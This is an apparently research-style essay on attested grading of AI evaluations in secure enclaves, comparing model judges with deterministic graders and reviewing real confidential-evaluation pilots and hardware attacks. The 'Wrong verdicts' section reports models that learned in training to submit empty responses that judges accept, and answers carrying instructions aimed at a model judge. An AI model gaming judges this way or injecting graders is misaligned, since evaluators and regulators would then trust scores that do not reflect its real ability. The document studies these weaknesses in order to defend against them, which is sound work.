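Repeatability can also hide close calls, because a judge that always breaks a near-tie the same way looks certain. The enclave should therefore log the verdict and the probability of each possible verdict, and return "undecided" when "correct" and "incorrect" are almost equally likely. Fu and colleagues suggest that the probabilities from one run may be enough to estimate how much the output would vary. This works best for judges that give their verdict immediately, because a judge that reasons first may reach a near-tie early in its reasoning, settle on one side,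 and then give that verdict a high probability.

Rerunning a judge takes far more time and compute than rerunning a script. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026), one judge took 281 seconds to give 612 verdicts and another took 855 seconds, or about 0.5 and 1.4 seconds per verdict. A SymPy check takes milliseconds and doesn't need a GPU. Ayyagari recommends running a judge at least five times. Five runs over 1,319 answers would take the slower judge about two and a half hours, which is manageable for one test but adds up for a service that grades hundreds of models.

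Zero-knowledge proofs could replace these reruns, but they are still much too slow. *Seal, Then Sample* took 13.9 hours to run and prove a single response from a model with 70 billion weights. At that rate, 1,319 verdicts would take more than two years.

### Wrong verdicts

Most model judges tend to accept wrong answers, whereas rule-based graders tend to reject correct ones. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on MATH-500 in which a rule-based grader rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. Some judges are strict, however, and one in the same survey rejected 39.2% of correct answers.

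Some judges even approve responses that contain no answer. Gupta and Joshi cover several studies in which judges passed empty or meaningless responses, in the worst cases most of the time, and larger judges were not reliably better. Some models learned during training to submit such responses instead of solving the problems. A model owner could exploit the same weakness without changing the judge, and every hash would still match.

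Responses can also contain instructions to the judge. A deterministic grader can treat an answer purely as data, but a model judge processes it the same way as its own prompt. Bicakci's design removes invisible text and odd characters from each submission and records what it removed, but Bicakci accepts that no filter will catch everything. For questions with short answers, ordinary code can help by rejecting empty responses and passing the judge only the final answer, cut to a fixed length, which leaves little room for persuasion. Essays can't be shortened this way because the judge needs the whole text.

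Adding more judges helps less than it might seem to, because they make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine frontier judges were worth only about two independent votes.

### What engineering can and can't fix

| | Deterministic grader | Model judge | What engineering can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | A script and a few libraries | Also weights, prompts and GPU code | Hash them all |
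| Hardware | One attested processor | A processor and at least one GPU | Attest both |
| Access | Both parties hold a copy | Some judges run only on their makers' servers | Use open weights or an attested service |
| Review | People can read the code | Nobody can read the weights | Very little so far |
| Repeat runs | The same verdict, if the programmer is careful | Close calls can flip | Fix the batches and the GPU, or accept slower arithmetic |
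| Time per verdict | Milliseconds | About a second | Reduce it |
| Hostile answers | The code treats them as data | They can influence the verdict | Filter them, with no guarantee |
| Usual mistake | Rejects unusual correct answers | Accepts wrong answers | Measure it on public answers |

With enough money and patience, two rivals could solve the problems of files, hardware and repeat runs today. Better attestation wouldn't make the weights readable or the judge less open to persuasion, because those problems come from using a language model at all.

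### When a judge is worth its cost

A judge's one real advantage is that it recognises correct answers in forms that no programmer expected. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of about 226,000 responses that rule-based graders had rejected, of which 38.5% were correct. Applying the rules first and sending only the rejected answers to a judge could recover such answers, but the judge would also receive every wrong answer the rules rejected and might accept some of them.

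The MATH-500 error rates show how much this matters. The figures in the table rest on the assumption that the judge is equally accurate on the answers the rules reject.

| Grader | Score of a model that is right 80% of the time | Score of a model that is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 71.7% | 35.8% |
| Judge only | 73.8% | 53.7% |
| Rules, then judge | 85.4% | 59.5% |

The combination comes closest to the true score for the stronger model. For the weaker one, it is nearly 20 points too high, while the rules alone are only about four points too low. A better judge would distort the score less, but the parties can't know how accurate a judge is on the secret answers. If they use the combination, they should also publish the score from the rules alone, so readers can see how much of the result depends on the judge.

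For mathematics and other tasks with short answers, a model judge is more useful before the session than during it. The parties can run it on public responses that the grader's rules rejected, have people check the responses it would accept, and add rules for the valid answer forms they find. The enclave then needs only a deterministic grader, so nobody has to attest the judge.

No set of rules can grade essays, explanations or open-ended advice, so the choice is between a model judge and human graders, who would have to see the secrets. An attested judge seems worth the extra difficulty here if both parties can run its weights, neither party made it, and they have measured its errors on public answers graded by people. They should also agree in advance on how close two scores must be to count as a tie.

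## How do two rivals run an attested grading session from start to finish?

The two rivals agree on the grader and commit to their secret files before the enclave starts. They then accept a score only if a signed report ties it to that grader and those files. The session below uses the Python grader for mathematics, built for a Nitro enclave. The evaluator has given the model owner 100 questions without the answers, and the owner has run its model on them and kept the outputs secret. The hashes are invented and cut to eight characters; real ones have 64 or 96.

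### Agreeing on the grader

The parties first write down their terms: the source commit, the settings, the rules for correct and undecided answers, and what the enclave may release. In this session it releases only totals.

The rivals also have to decide who launches the enclave. According to Trask and colleagues, that party gains only one special privilege, the ability to turn the enclave off. But its server passes on the enclave's messages, so the party could read a disappointing score, withhold the other side's copy and blame a crash. Renting the server from a neutral cloud company doesn't prevent this, because the party renting it still controls it. The rivals should therefore announce each session publicly before it starts, so that a missing score is at least visible.

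Each party then builds the image on its own machines, and both sign the values they get:

```
source commit   9f3c21ab
settings        5d0e77c4
PCR0            b81f4e02
PCR1            c46a90d7
PCR2            17e5d3b9
```

This step prevents anyone from swapping the grader. If the owner launched a version with a looser tolerance, PCR0 and PCR2 would no longer match the signed list. A signed text file is enough for two rivals with one grader. For organisations whose programs change often, AWS describes a "notary", a service that stores approved measurements and accepts a new one only when enough authorised people have signed it.

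### Committing to the secret files

Next, each party publishes a commitment to its file:

```
C_A = H("answers" ‖ salt_A ‖ answer file) = e20b6f58
C_O = H("outputs" ‖ salt_O ‖ output file) = 4a97c1de
```

H is the SHA-256 hash function, and each salt is 32 random bytes that the party keeps secret. The program puts each item's length before it, so nobody can move bytes from one item to the next without changing the hash.

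Without the salt, the owner could find the answers by guessing. Suppose the evaluator published a separate hash for each answer, and the first answer was a whole number below a million. A laptop could hash every candidate in about a second. If the answer was 42, the owner would recognise its hash, because the SHA-256 hash of 42 always begins with 73475cb4.

Without the salt, hashing the whole file together gives only limited protection. An owner with a good model might be sure of 90 answers and have four candidates for each of the other ten. The owner could then hash all 4¹⁰ possible files, about a million, and a match would confirm all 100 answers. With the salt, the owner would also have to guess 256 random bits, which nobody can do.

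The evaluator's commitment prevents it from substituting another answer key. For example, it can't learn that the model scored 87, claim that it sent an outdated file, and produce a "corrected" key that lowers the score to 79. If it tests several companies' models, it can use the same file and salt each time, and the companies can see from the matching commitments that nobody got a harder key. The owner's commitment likewise prevents the owner from changing the model's outputs, which it might otherwise want to improve if the answers leaked.

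The labels "answers" and "outputs" prevent the owner from passing off the evaluator's answer key as its model's outputs. Without them, the owner could copy the evaluator's commitment, wait for the evaluator's encrypted upload, and submit copies of both as its own. The owner couldn't read the upload, but the enclave would grade the answer key against itself and give the model 100 out of 100. With the labels, the copied file doesn't match the copied commitment.

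### Checking a fresh report

The owner now launches the enclave. The grader generates a key pair, asks each party for a random number (a *nonce*), and combines both nonces with the session number:

```
n = H(2 ‖ evaluator's nonce ‖ owner's nonce) = 83d15f0a
```

The enclave then requests an attestation report that contains *n* and a hash of its public key. Each party checks AWS's signature, compares the three PCRs with the signed list, and recalculates *n*. An old report would contain different nonces, so nobody can replay one. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar protocol for running whole benchmarks in enclaves. The paper leaves replay prevention out of its description but notes that a real system needs it.

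On Intel or AMD hardware, the parties should also set a minimum firmware version. Machines with known flaws can still sign valid reports, and the version number is often the only way to identify these machines. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration*, an advisory about one such flaw, lists the lowest version that a verifier should accept for each processor family.

A fresh attestation report identifies the software but not the machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) covers research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on connections that combine attestation with TLS, the usual encryption for web traffic. An attacker could silently divert such a connection from the intended server to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affects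 products including the system Meta uses for private AI processing in WhatsApp.

Two rivals can reduce the risk of a diverted connection by agreeing on the server beforehand and checking PCR4, which identifies it. They should also encrypt their files with the public key in the attestation report, so that diverting the connection alone doesn't reveal the files' contents.

### Sending the files and grading them

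Each party encrypts its file and salt and sends them to the enclave through the host. The host can't read them, but it could keep copies and decrypt them years later if somebody broke the encryption. Schnabl and colleagues used conventional encryption in their prototype and suggest that real systems could use methods designed to resist quantum computers. That seems wise for an answer key the evaluator hopes to use for a long time.

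The grader decrypts both files, recalculates the commitments from what it received, and stops if either doesn't match. It accepts one file from each party, grades once and shuts down. If it accepted a second file of outputs, the owner could use the first score to improve the second attempt.

Even an enclave that works as designed can leak information through its behaviour. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) responds to research in which a malicious host inferred sensitive data from how a protected machine used its memory. Intel says the software inside the enclave should prevent such leaks. That is hard for a grader that uses SymPy, because an exact match takes microseconds and a symbolic comparison takes milliseconds. A host that can time each question learns which outputs differed in form from the reference answers.

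The grader can hide most of this by taking the questions in a secret random order, with a seed made from both salts. The host might then see that 20 comparisons were slow, but not which 20.

### Binding the score to the report

The grader finds 87 correct answers, 12 incorrect ones and one that it can't decide. It now calculates the value that goes in the report's user-data field:

```
F = H(n ‖ s ‖ C_A ‖ C_O ‖ r) = 2fb86d13

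n = 83d15f0a   session nonce
s = 5d0e77c4   hash of the grader's settings
C_A = e20b6f58 commitment to the answers
C_O = 4a97c1de commitment to the outputs
r = correct 87, incorrect 12, undecided 1, log 6c02be91
```

The hardware signs a second report containing F, and the enclave releases it with the five items. Anyone can hash the items and compare the result with F. If the owner changed the score from 87 to 91, the hashes would differ. AWS recommends the same approach for messages that enclaves exchange through an untrusted server. Imamura uses a similar formula for certificates about source code, but without a nonce, because people reuse those certificates and don't need to know that they are fresh. A score needs a nonce because the owner could otherwise present an old result as the outcome of a new session.

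Schnabl and colleagues say that their attestation binds the result to the model and the test, but in their printed pseudocode the enclave attests only the hashes of the model and the test and publishes the result separately. If a programmer copied that line exactly, the host could pair a genuine attestation report with an invented score.

The host could also launch a second copy of the grader, which would have the right PCRs. But that copy would have a different private key, so it couldn't decrypt the files. Without the files, it couldn't reproduce the commitments, as long as the grader always calculates them itself.

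The last item in *r* is a hash of the verdicts on all 100 questions. The parties may need this hash later to compare two runs. It needs a salt too, because without one someone could find the verdicts by trying every possible arrangement. There are about 92 quadrillion ways to arrange 87 correct, 12 incorrect and one undecided verdict. A hundred graphics cards, each computing ten billion hashes a second, could test them all in about a day, and an owner who already knew some of the verdicts would need much less time. The grader can use both parties' salts together, since neither party knows the other's.

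### Numbering the sessions

A signed score can be genuine and still mislead if the parties ran several sessions and published only the best one. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found one leading AI company had tested 27 private variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and published the top scorer. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly and writes new answers for every session. On 100 questions, its score will typically vary by about four points either way. The best of 27 sessions would be close to 88, and all 27 reports would pass verification.

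Neither party can secretly run several sessions and publish only one, because each session needs files from both. They could do it together, though, since an evaluator that charges by the session might not mind if its customer publishes only one. This would put outsiders, such as regulators and buyers, at risk.

The enclave can't count sessions because it starts with an empty memory each time, and the host could reset a counter stored on its disk. The parties therefore number the sessions in a public log that nobody can alter unnoticed. Each entry includes a hash of the previous one, so removing an entry breaks the chain. Before the parties upload anything, they publish an opening entry with the session number, the PCRs and both commitments. After the session, they publish either the score and its report or the reason there is no score.

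The example is session 2. Session 1 might have ended without a score because the evaluator's file had Windows line endings and so didn't match its commitment. Anyone can read that explanation in the log and judge whether it is plausible. If sessions 1 to 26 had all been logged as crashes, nobody should believe the score from session 27. Readers should also reject a score that has no opening entry. The log's operator could still show different versions of the log to different people, so both parties should save the latest hash and compare it with other readers' copies.

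The parties should also limit the number of sessions for each answer key, and one is the safest limit. If an owner replaces one output with a blank, the total will fall by one only if that output was correct. After 100 such sessions, the owner would know which of its outputs were correct.

Keeping the answers secret makes cheating outside the log less useful. The owner can generate 27 sets of outputs on its own machines, but it can't tell which set is best without the answers.

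### Trusting the hardware

All these checks rely on the chip's signature. Trask and colleagues point out that the lowest layers of an enclave, the processor's microcode and security firmware, are closed source, so outsiders can't rebuild them. They find it somewhat reassuring that every customer gets the same firmware, which makes it hard to target one victim. Even so, a manufacturer could sign a false report or lose control of the keys that certify its chips.

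Cloud services need trust too. Nitro leaves the parties in the example depending on AWS for everything, and Confidential Space would add Google.

Attacks published since 2025 show that whoever runs the machine can sometimes break an enclave's guarantees alone. Trask and colleagues are therefore too optimistic when they argue that a cloud provider would have to collude with the chip's manufacturer to do so. Someone using TEE.fail, the October 2025 attack on signing keys, could sign a report for a fake enclave, receive both parties' files and invent a score. SecurityWeek reports that the attack also breaks the attestation of NVIDIA's GPUs, which matters when a model does the grading.

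*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes a device, built from $159 worth of parts, that makes a server's memory keep old data when the processor tries to update it. An attacker needs a few minutes of physical access to the server to install the device and must also control the server's software. On Intel TDX, the researchers gave their own virtual machine the launch measurement of a legitimate one, and the hardware signed a valid report. In a grading session, this attack would let a doctored grader pass as the agreed one.

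XCA's *Mior* (2026) presents an attack that can forge reports on AMD's SEV-SNP without any such device in the memory. The attacker needs control of the hypervisor and the BIOS, the firmware that starts the server, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). Skyfall, another attack announced the same week, reads secrets from AMD's protected machines but doesn't forge reports.

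The manufacturers respond differently to physical attacks and software attacks. Intel's notice about the TEE.fail attack, *TEE.fail* (2025), repeated that physical attacks of this type are outside the scope of its products' protections. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gave the same reason for not planning a fix. However, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes extra protections released in December 2025 against another attack that requires physical access, which AMD also considered out of scope.

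The Hacker News reports that AMD listed firmware to fix Mior and microcode to fix Skyfall, both dated August 12, 2026. AMD planned to send server makers further updates in November for Skyfall and in December for Mior. Customers then have to get the updates from their server makers, so some machines will probably stay vulnerable for months. Anyone planning a session on AMD hardware this winter should ask the host which updates it has installed and check the version in the attestation report.

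Manufacturers won't fix some attacks, so the parties have to keep each other away from the machine. A neutral cloud host, as with attested builds, is a reasonable choice for two commercial rivals. It is less suitable for rival governments, because a government can order a cloud company on its own territory to give it access to the machine. De Meulemeester and colleagues list such legal orders among the ways an attacker could get access, along with bribed or dishonest technicians and tampering during delivery.

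### Grading on two vendors' hardware

The rivals can depend less on any single manufacturer by grading the same files twice, for example in a Nitro enclave and in a TDX machine at another cloud company. TDX is a better choice than SGX if they may want to repeat the session years later, because Intel plans to phase out SGX after its Diamond Rapids processors, according to *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* (Tom's Hardware).

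Both images contain the same grader, libraries and settings, but their measurements differ, so the parties need a reference value for each. Each enclave checks the uploaded files against the same commitments. The two values of *r* must then match exactly, including the hash of the verdicts.

A deterministic grader is most useful when the parties compare the enclaves' results. If the enclaves disagree on even one question, either somebody has tampered with a machine or the grader has a bug that the parties missed in testing. With a model judge, a small disagreement might come from a close call, so an attacker who changed only a few verdicts could go unnoticed. A mismatch doesn't show which machine is wrong, so the parties should not publish a score until they have found the cause or graded the files on a third platform.

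The two rivals can compare the published results themselves, so their enclaves don't need to communicate. This avoids a circular dependency. If each enclave had to recognise the other, each image would need to contain the other's measurement. Adding a measurement to one image changes that image's own measurement, so the other image would need updating, and the updates would never end. Imamura found a solution in which each program carries enough information to reconstruct the other's source and rebuild it.

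Adding a second enclave makes the score harder to forge because, as with builds on several manufacturers' chips, one uncompromised platform is enough to protect the result. It also raises the risk of a leak, because a single compromised platform can expose both parties' files, as Schnabl and colleagues note. If each platform independently has a 5% chance of being compromised, the chance that an attacker controls both and can forge matching scores is 0.25%. The chance that at least one leaks is 9.75%, nearly twice the risk of using one enclave.

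The real chances aren't independent, because DDRop works on both Intel and AMD hardware. The same dishonest technician could also compromise two machines in one building, so the parties should use different hosts as well as different chips. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on whether they fear a forged score or a leaked answer key more. For a regulator's decision, a forged score is probably worse, but an evaluator that has spent years writing questions may consider the leak worse.

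### Proving the verdicts without trusting the chip

A *zero-knowledge virtual machine* (zkVM) runs a program and produces a zero-knowledge proof that it gave a particular result. For a grading session, the proof would establish this statement:

```
There are an answer file, an output file and two salts
that match C_A and C_O, and for these files the grader
with the agreed hash returns r.
```

Whoever produces the proof still has to see both files, so neither rival can produce it. The rivals could instead run the zkVM inside an enclave. A broken chip might then leak the files, but it couldn't produce a valid proof of a false score. This protects the score better than a second enclave does, because the score's correctness no longer depends on any chip manufacturer. The rivals would have to trust the zkVM's design and code instead.

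Imamura explains that a zkVM spares programmers from rewriting their program as a system of equations, but proving a whole software build still takes an impractical amount of computation. Comparing 100 pairs of fractions is a tiny job next to a build, but not if it's done by running SymPy inside a Python interpreter, so the parties would probably need a second, simpler grader in a compiled language.

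The rivals could test the two graders on the same public pairs and require identical verdicts. In the session, the simple grader would prove its verdicts on the numerical answers, and these would have to match the enclave's exactly. The rivals could leave the answers that need symbolic algebra to the enclaves.

### Inspecting the instrument together

MacArthur and colleagues require that both sides in nuclear arms control trust the instrument, and the same requirement applies to a grader. Two rivals meet it for the software by rebuilding the grader and comparing hashes, but not for the processor, which they have to accept from its manufacturer.

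Governments could go further than companies here. They could buy a batch of identical servers, guard them jointly, pick one at random for the session and let each side's engineers take some of the others apart. Joint guarding would stop anyone from installing a device like DDRop's unnoticed, and random selection would make it risky to plant one beforehand. But no inspection of this kind could find a fault the manufacturer had hidden among a modern processor's billions of transistors. The two sides could run a small deterministic grader on a much simpler chip that their engineers have a better chance of checking, but they couldn't do this with a large model judge.

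## What have real confidential evaluations attested so far?

Real confidential evaluations have mostly attested the software that ran the model. None seems to have published a score signed together with the hash of a grader that both sides could rebuild. Most aimed to protect secrets, which doesn't require proving how the model's answers were scored. How close each came to publishing such a score depends on what the hardware measured, who could rebuild it, where the grading happened and what the signature covered.

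### First attempts in 2024

*TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) describes a platform from Microsoft Research India for testing private models on private benchmarks. It defines a score as a simple deterministic grader does, as the share of the model's outputs that match their labels. The enclave version compares outputs with labels inside a protected virtual machine with an NVIDIA H100 GPU.

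The researchers used public models and datasets, and mainly wanted to know how much the protection would slow evaluation. A Llama model with 7 billion weights took 0.0535 seconds per sample in the enclave and 0.0530 outside it. They also tried a purely cryptographic method, in which two computers calculate the result together without either seeing the other's data. That took about 230 times as long as the enclave, and a test of 5,153 samples required the computers to exchange about 199 terabytes. These demands help explain why later trials used enclaves. The certificate that the platform issues for each evaluation authenticates the parties and protects their connection, but it doesn't identify the code that compares outputs with labels.

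*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports a two-party evaluation piloted later that year by the UK AI Safety Institute, Anthropic and OpenMined, the non-profit that develops PySyft. GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the confidential model and data. Both parties approved and signed the code before it ran in an AMD enclave on Microsoft's cloud, and services run by Microsoft and NVIDIA checked the attestation. The code only ran the model, so there was no grader to attest. The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Computing took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run.

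### An auditor's code in a Nitro enclave

The 2025 prototype by Schnabl and colleagues did grade inside the enclave. Their protocol has three stages:

1. If the model is too big for the test machine, an enclave compresses it and signs the hashes of both versions.
2. A fresh enclave receives the model from its owner and the audit code and test data from the auditor. It runs the test in a sandbox, publishes the result and an attestation in a public log, and shuts down.
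3. When customers use the model later, another enclave loads it only if its hash matches the audited one, and signs each reply.

A grading session alone doesn't stop an owner from getting a good score with one model and selling another. The protocol's last stage lets a customer check that the model answering them is the one the auditor tested. If the owner had to compress the model before the test, though, the score is for the compressed copy and only estimates the full model's score.

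The prototype ran Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, compressed to four bits each, in a Nitro enclave without a GPU. It used 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, each with a different kind of grader. For MMLU, a multiple-choice test, the grader compares a letter with the answer key. For XSum, a small language model called BERT measures how similar a summary is to a reference summary. For ToxicChat, a small classifier labels each response as toxic or not. Schnabl and colleagues also list tests of document retrieval and tests that use a language model as judge, but ran neither.

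Even a multiple-choice grader needs a rule for handling responses it can't read. The model scored 51.4% on MMLU with these responses included and 57.4% without them, so they must have been about one in ten. A valid attestation could accompany either score, so the parties would need to agree on the rule beforehand.

Repeating the whole test could not have confirmed the score either. The same compressed model scored 52.6% and 48.6% on two ordinary servers, although every run started from the same random seed. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the differences to random sampling in the model's answers. Saving the answers and repeating only the grading would avoid this problem.

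The enclave generated 1.84 tokens per second, against 202 on a GPU. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on the comparable ordinary server and $0.12 on the GPU. The paper reports that the enclave cost 2.2 times as much as an ordinary processor and 21.7 times as much as a GPU, but the second figure seems to be a mistake, because 21.7 is the ratio between the ordinary server and the GPU. The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. Almost all of that comes from running a language model without a GPU, and checking 500 letters against a key would cost almost nothing on any of these machines.

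The model's owner can verify less. Anyone can rebuild the enclave's base image from published scripts, but the audit code arrives encrypted after launch, and the auditor shares it only with the regulator. A single hash covers both the code and the test data, so if it changes between two audits, the owner can't tell whether the auditor replaced a question or loosened a rule. Hashing the two separately would easily fix this. The printed protocol also leaves the result out of the signed report, as described earlier, but that is just as easy to correct.

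### Gemini and the hidden prompts

On August 27, 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that outsiders had tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on prompts Google could not see. This was the first such test with real secrets on both sides. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, two organisations took turns as evaluator.

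AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, ran its evaluation first. It tried to elicit help with weapons, cyberattacks, violent crime and other harms, using prompts from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. No model had ever processed these prompts. Singapore's AI Safety Institute followed with its own prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context.

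According to the accompanying technical report by Trask and colleagues, the evaluation ran on a single Google Cloud machine with Intel's TDX and an H100 GPU, under Confidential Space. The attested software included PySyft, Google's libraries for running Gemini and NVIDIA's attestation tools.

PySyft handles the negotiation between the parties. Each side can upload a mock version of its secret, such as a fake model that accepts the same commands, so that the other can write code without seeing the original. PySyft runs the real code only after each side has read and approved the other's, so security depends heavily on this review. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-31220* (2026), version 0.9.5 and earlier ran approved code without proper isolation or any automatic security check. The pilot used the later 0.10 series.

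Each party may also redact parts of its code. The other party can still meaningfully approve it, the argument goes, because every program is built from smaller functions that are, at some level, too basic to be secret. A tool called syft-restrict checks that the redacted parts call only functions on an agreed list, such as adding two arrays of numbers. If no function on the list can send data out of the enclave, the redacted code can't either.

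This is a sensible way to protect prompts from a model owner's hidden code, but it does much less to protect a model owner from a hidden grader. Any reasonable list of allowed operations would include subtraction, multiplication and comparison, and a grader could use those alone to accept 10,001 when the correct answer is 10,000. The model owner would know that the redacted grader couldn't leak the model's outputs, but not whether it marked them fairly. An automatic auditor like the one Imamura proposes could apply more rules, if someone could specify what makes a grader fair.

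### What AVERI had to accept

Trask and colleagues say that all enclave software above the chip's firmware should have public source code and builds that any outsider can reproduce. They acknowledge that the pilot didn't meet this standard.

Google's code for running Gemini uses proprietary functions, and replacing them all with open-source ones would have taken too much engineering work. AVERI went ahead with the evaluation knowing that, as a result, it could not inspect all the code and syft-restrict could not check all of it against the list.

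Google publishes the operating system's source code and reference values, and outsiders have validated the process that builds it. But nobody outside Google can reproduce a particular build, because Google's private signing keys are among the inputs. Google's own services also sign and verify the attestation report.

Google therefore owned the model, ran the machine, built the operating system and vouched for the report. Intel's and NVIDIA's hardware protected AVERI's prompts from Google, but AVERI depended on Google to tell it what that hardware had measured. Google also had physical access to the server, which the recent attacks on enclaves require. There is no sign that Google abused any of this, and AVERI may reasonably have judged that Google had too much to lose to cheat in a pilot it had publicly announced. A competitor of Google would probably not accept the same terms.

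### Who graded the answers

AVERI's staff decrypted Gemini's responses and graded them outside the enclave, although in the paper's general scheme the enclave runs the benchmark and releases only aggregate results.

The attestation is evidence that Gemini's software generated the responses in a protected machine alongside PySyft, to the extent that one trusts Google's signature. It provides no evidence about the staff's verdicts, including which criteria they applied, whether two of them would have agreed, or whether anyone changed a verdict afterwards.

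AVERI may find it hard to prove to anyone else even that the responses came from the enclave. Under the paper's design, the key in the attestation report secures the connection, so AVERI itself could tell. But the parties request their signed hash at launch, and the published procedure includes no later signature over the responses. Both outsiders and Google, which saw neither the prompts nor the responses, would have to take AVERI's word for what Gemini wrote.

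Human grading was still a reasonable choice for AVERI. Deciding whether a response gives real help with a weapon takes judgement, so the alternative was a model judge, which has its own difficulties. Google had also agreed to let AVERI see the responses, so grading them outside the enclave exposed nothing that Google was trying to hide. Two rivals would face a harder problem than this pilot did if they wanted to keep the model's outputs from the evaluator.

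The paper reports no score from either evaluation, so there is nothing to dispute yet. If a later pilot publishes one, it would take little extra work for the enclave to sign a hash of the responses and for the evaluator to publish commitments to its grading criteria and verdicts. A reviewer trusted by both sides could then regrade the same responses and compare verdicts.

### Two more tests from 2026

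The other trials of 2026 involved no real secrets. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes one from June. It is a vendor's account, written for Tinfoil, which supplied the enclave platform. Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, wanted to know whether auditors could study a large model's internal calculations inside an enclave. It ran GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion weights, on eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs with a tool that copies out those calculations as the model runs.

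Confidential mode slowed GLM-5.1 by about 33% with the tool attached, compared with 7% in ordinary use. Most of the difference arose because the tool has to turn off a shortcut in which the GPU records the operations for one token and replays them with a single instruction. Without the shortcut, the CPU sends hundreds of separate instructions per token, and confidential mode slows communication between the CPU and GPU. A grader that only needs the model's text can leave the shortcut on.

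McCann-Sayles and Verma promise both parties cryptographic proof of exactly what ran, but they report only timings, with no graded score or signed result. Their test makes a good case that the hardware can handle a very large model, but it does not demonstrate the promised proof.

*PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes the research prototype whose signature covers the most so far. The system runs on TDX and an H100. It measures an operation, its inputs and its outputs, and puts all of them into one signed report. The operation can be training, compression, a chat session or an evaluation. For an evaluation, one signature can tie the score to the code, the model and the test data. Whoever requested the evaluation can pass the report to a regulator or a customer, who can check it without having taken part.

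The system slows common operations by less than 11%. Much of the paper concerns datasets too large for protected memory. For these, the enclave hashes each record as it reads it and combines the hashes regardless of order. A grader wouldn't need this method because an answer key is small enough to load and hash at once. Chantasantitam and colleagues checked their protocol with a program that searches for logical flaws, but they leave physical attacks out of scope.

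### What a full trial would need

The table sets out how far each trial got.

| Trial | What the hardware measured | Who could rebuild it | Where grading happened | What the signature covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMined pilot, 2024 | The enclave's software | No rebuild reported | No grading | The enclave's software; both parties also signed the code |
| Schnabl and colleagues, 2025 | The base image; its software then hashed the model and the audit | Anyone for the image, but not the audit code | In the enclave | The image and both hashes, but not the result as printed |
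| Gemini evaluation, 2026 | The operating system and attested software | Nobody outside Google for the operating system | At AVERI, by its staff | The software at launch |
| Tinfoil and Pour Demain, 2026 | The enclave's software | No rebuild reported | No graded score reported | No signed result reported |
| Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026 | The enclave's software, which then measured code, inputs and outputs | Code not yet public when the paper appeared | In the enclave, for evaluations | Code, inputs and outputs together |

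The conference abstract *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* (2026) describes enclave technology as ready for production, but says the tools for evaluating models on top of it still need to be built and tested. The same seems true of graders, since each part of an attested grading session exists somewhere but nobody appears to have put them together.

Doing so would not require new hardware. Two parties could repeat the Gemini evaluation with mathematics questions and build a deterministic grader into the container, so that the container's digest covered it. After grading, the program could request a second token from Confidential Space and supply a hash of the score and both commitments as a nonce, which the token would repeat. Google would still be signing the token for an evaluation of its own model. But a grader needs only the outputs and the answers, not the weights, so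 Google could run Gemini on its own machines and send the encrypted outputs to a grading enclave at another company, on a platform whose whole image both sides could rebuild.

Trask and colleagues say that the main obstacle is now the time people spend on legal agreements and code review, rather than hardware speed. The 2024 pilot was consistent with this, since reaching agreement over a trivial test took nearly 27 of its 28 minutes. In that respect a grader is a good place to start, because a page of Python and three libraries is far less to review than the software that runs Gemini, and the grader's owner has no trade secrets to redact.
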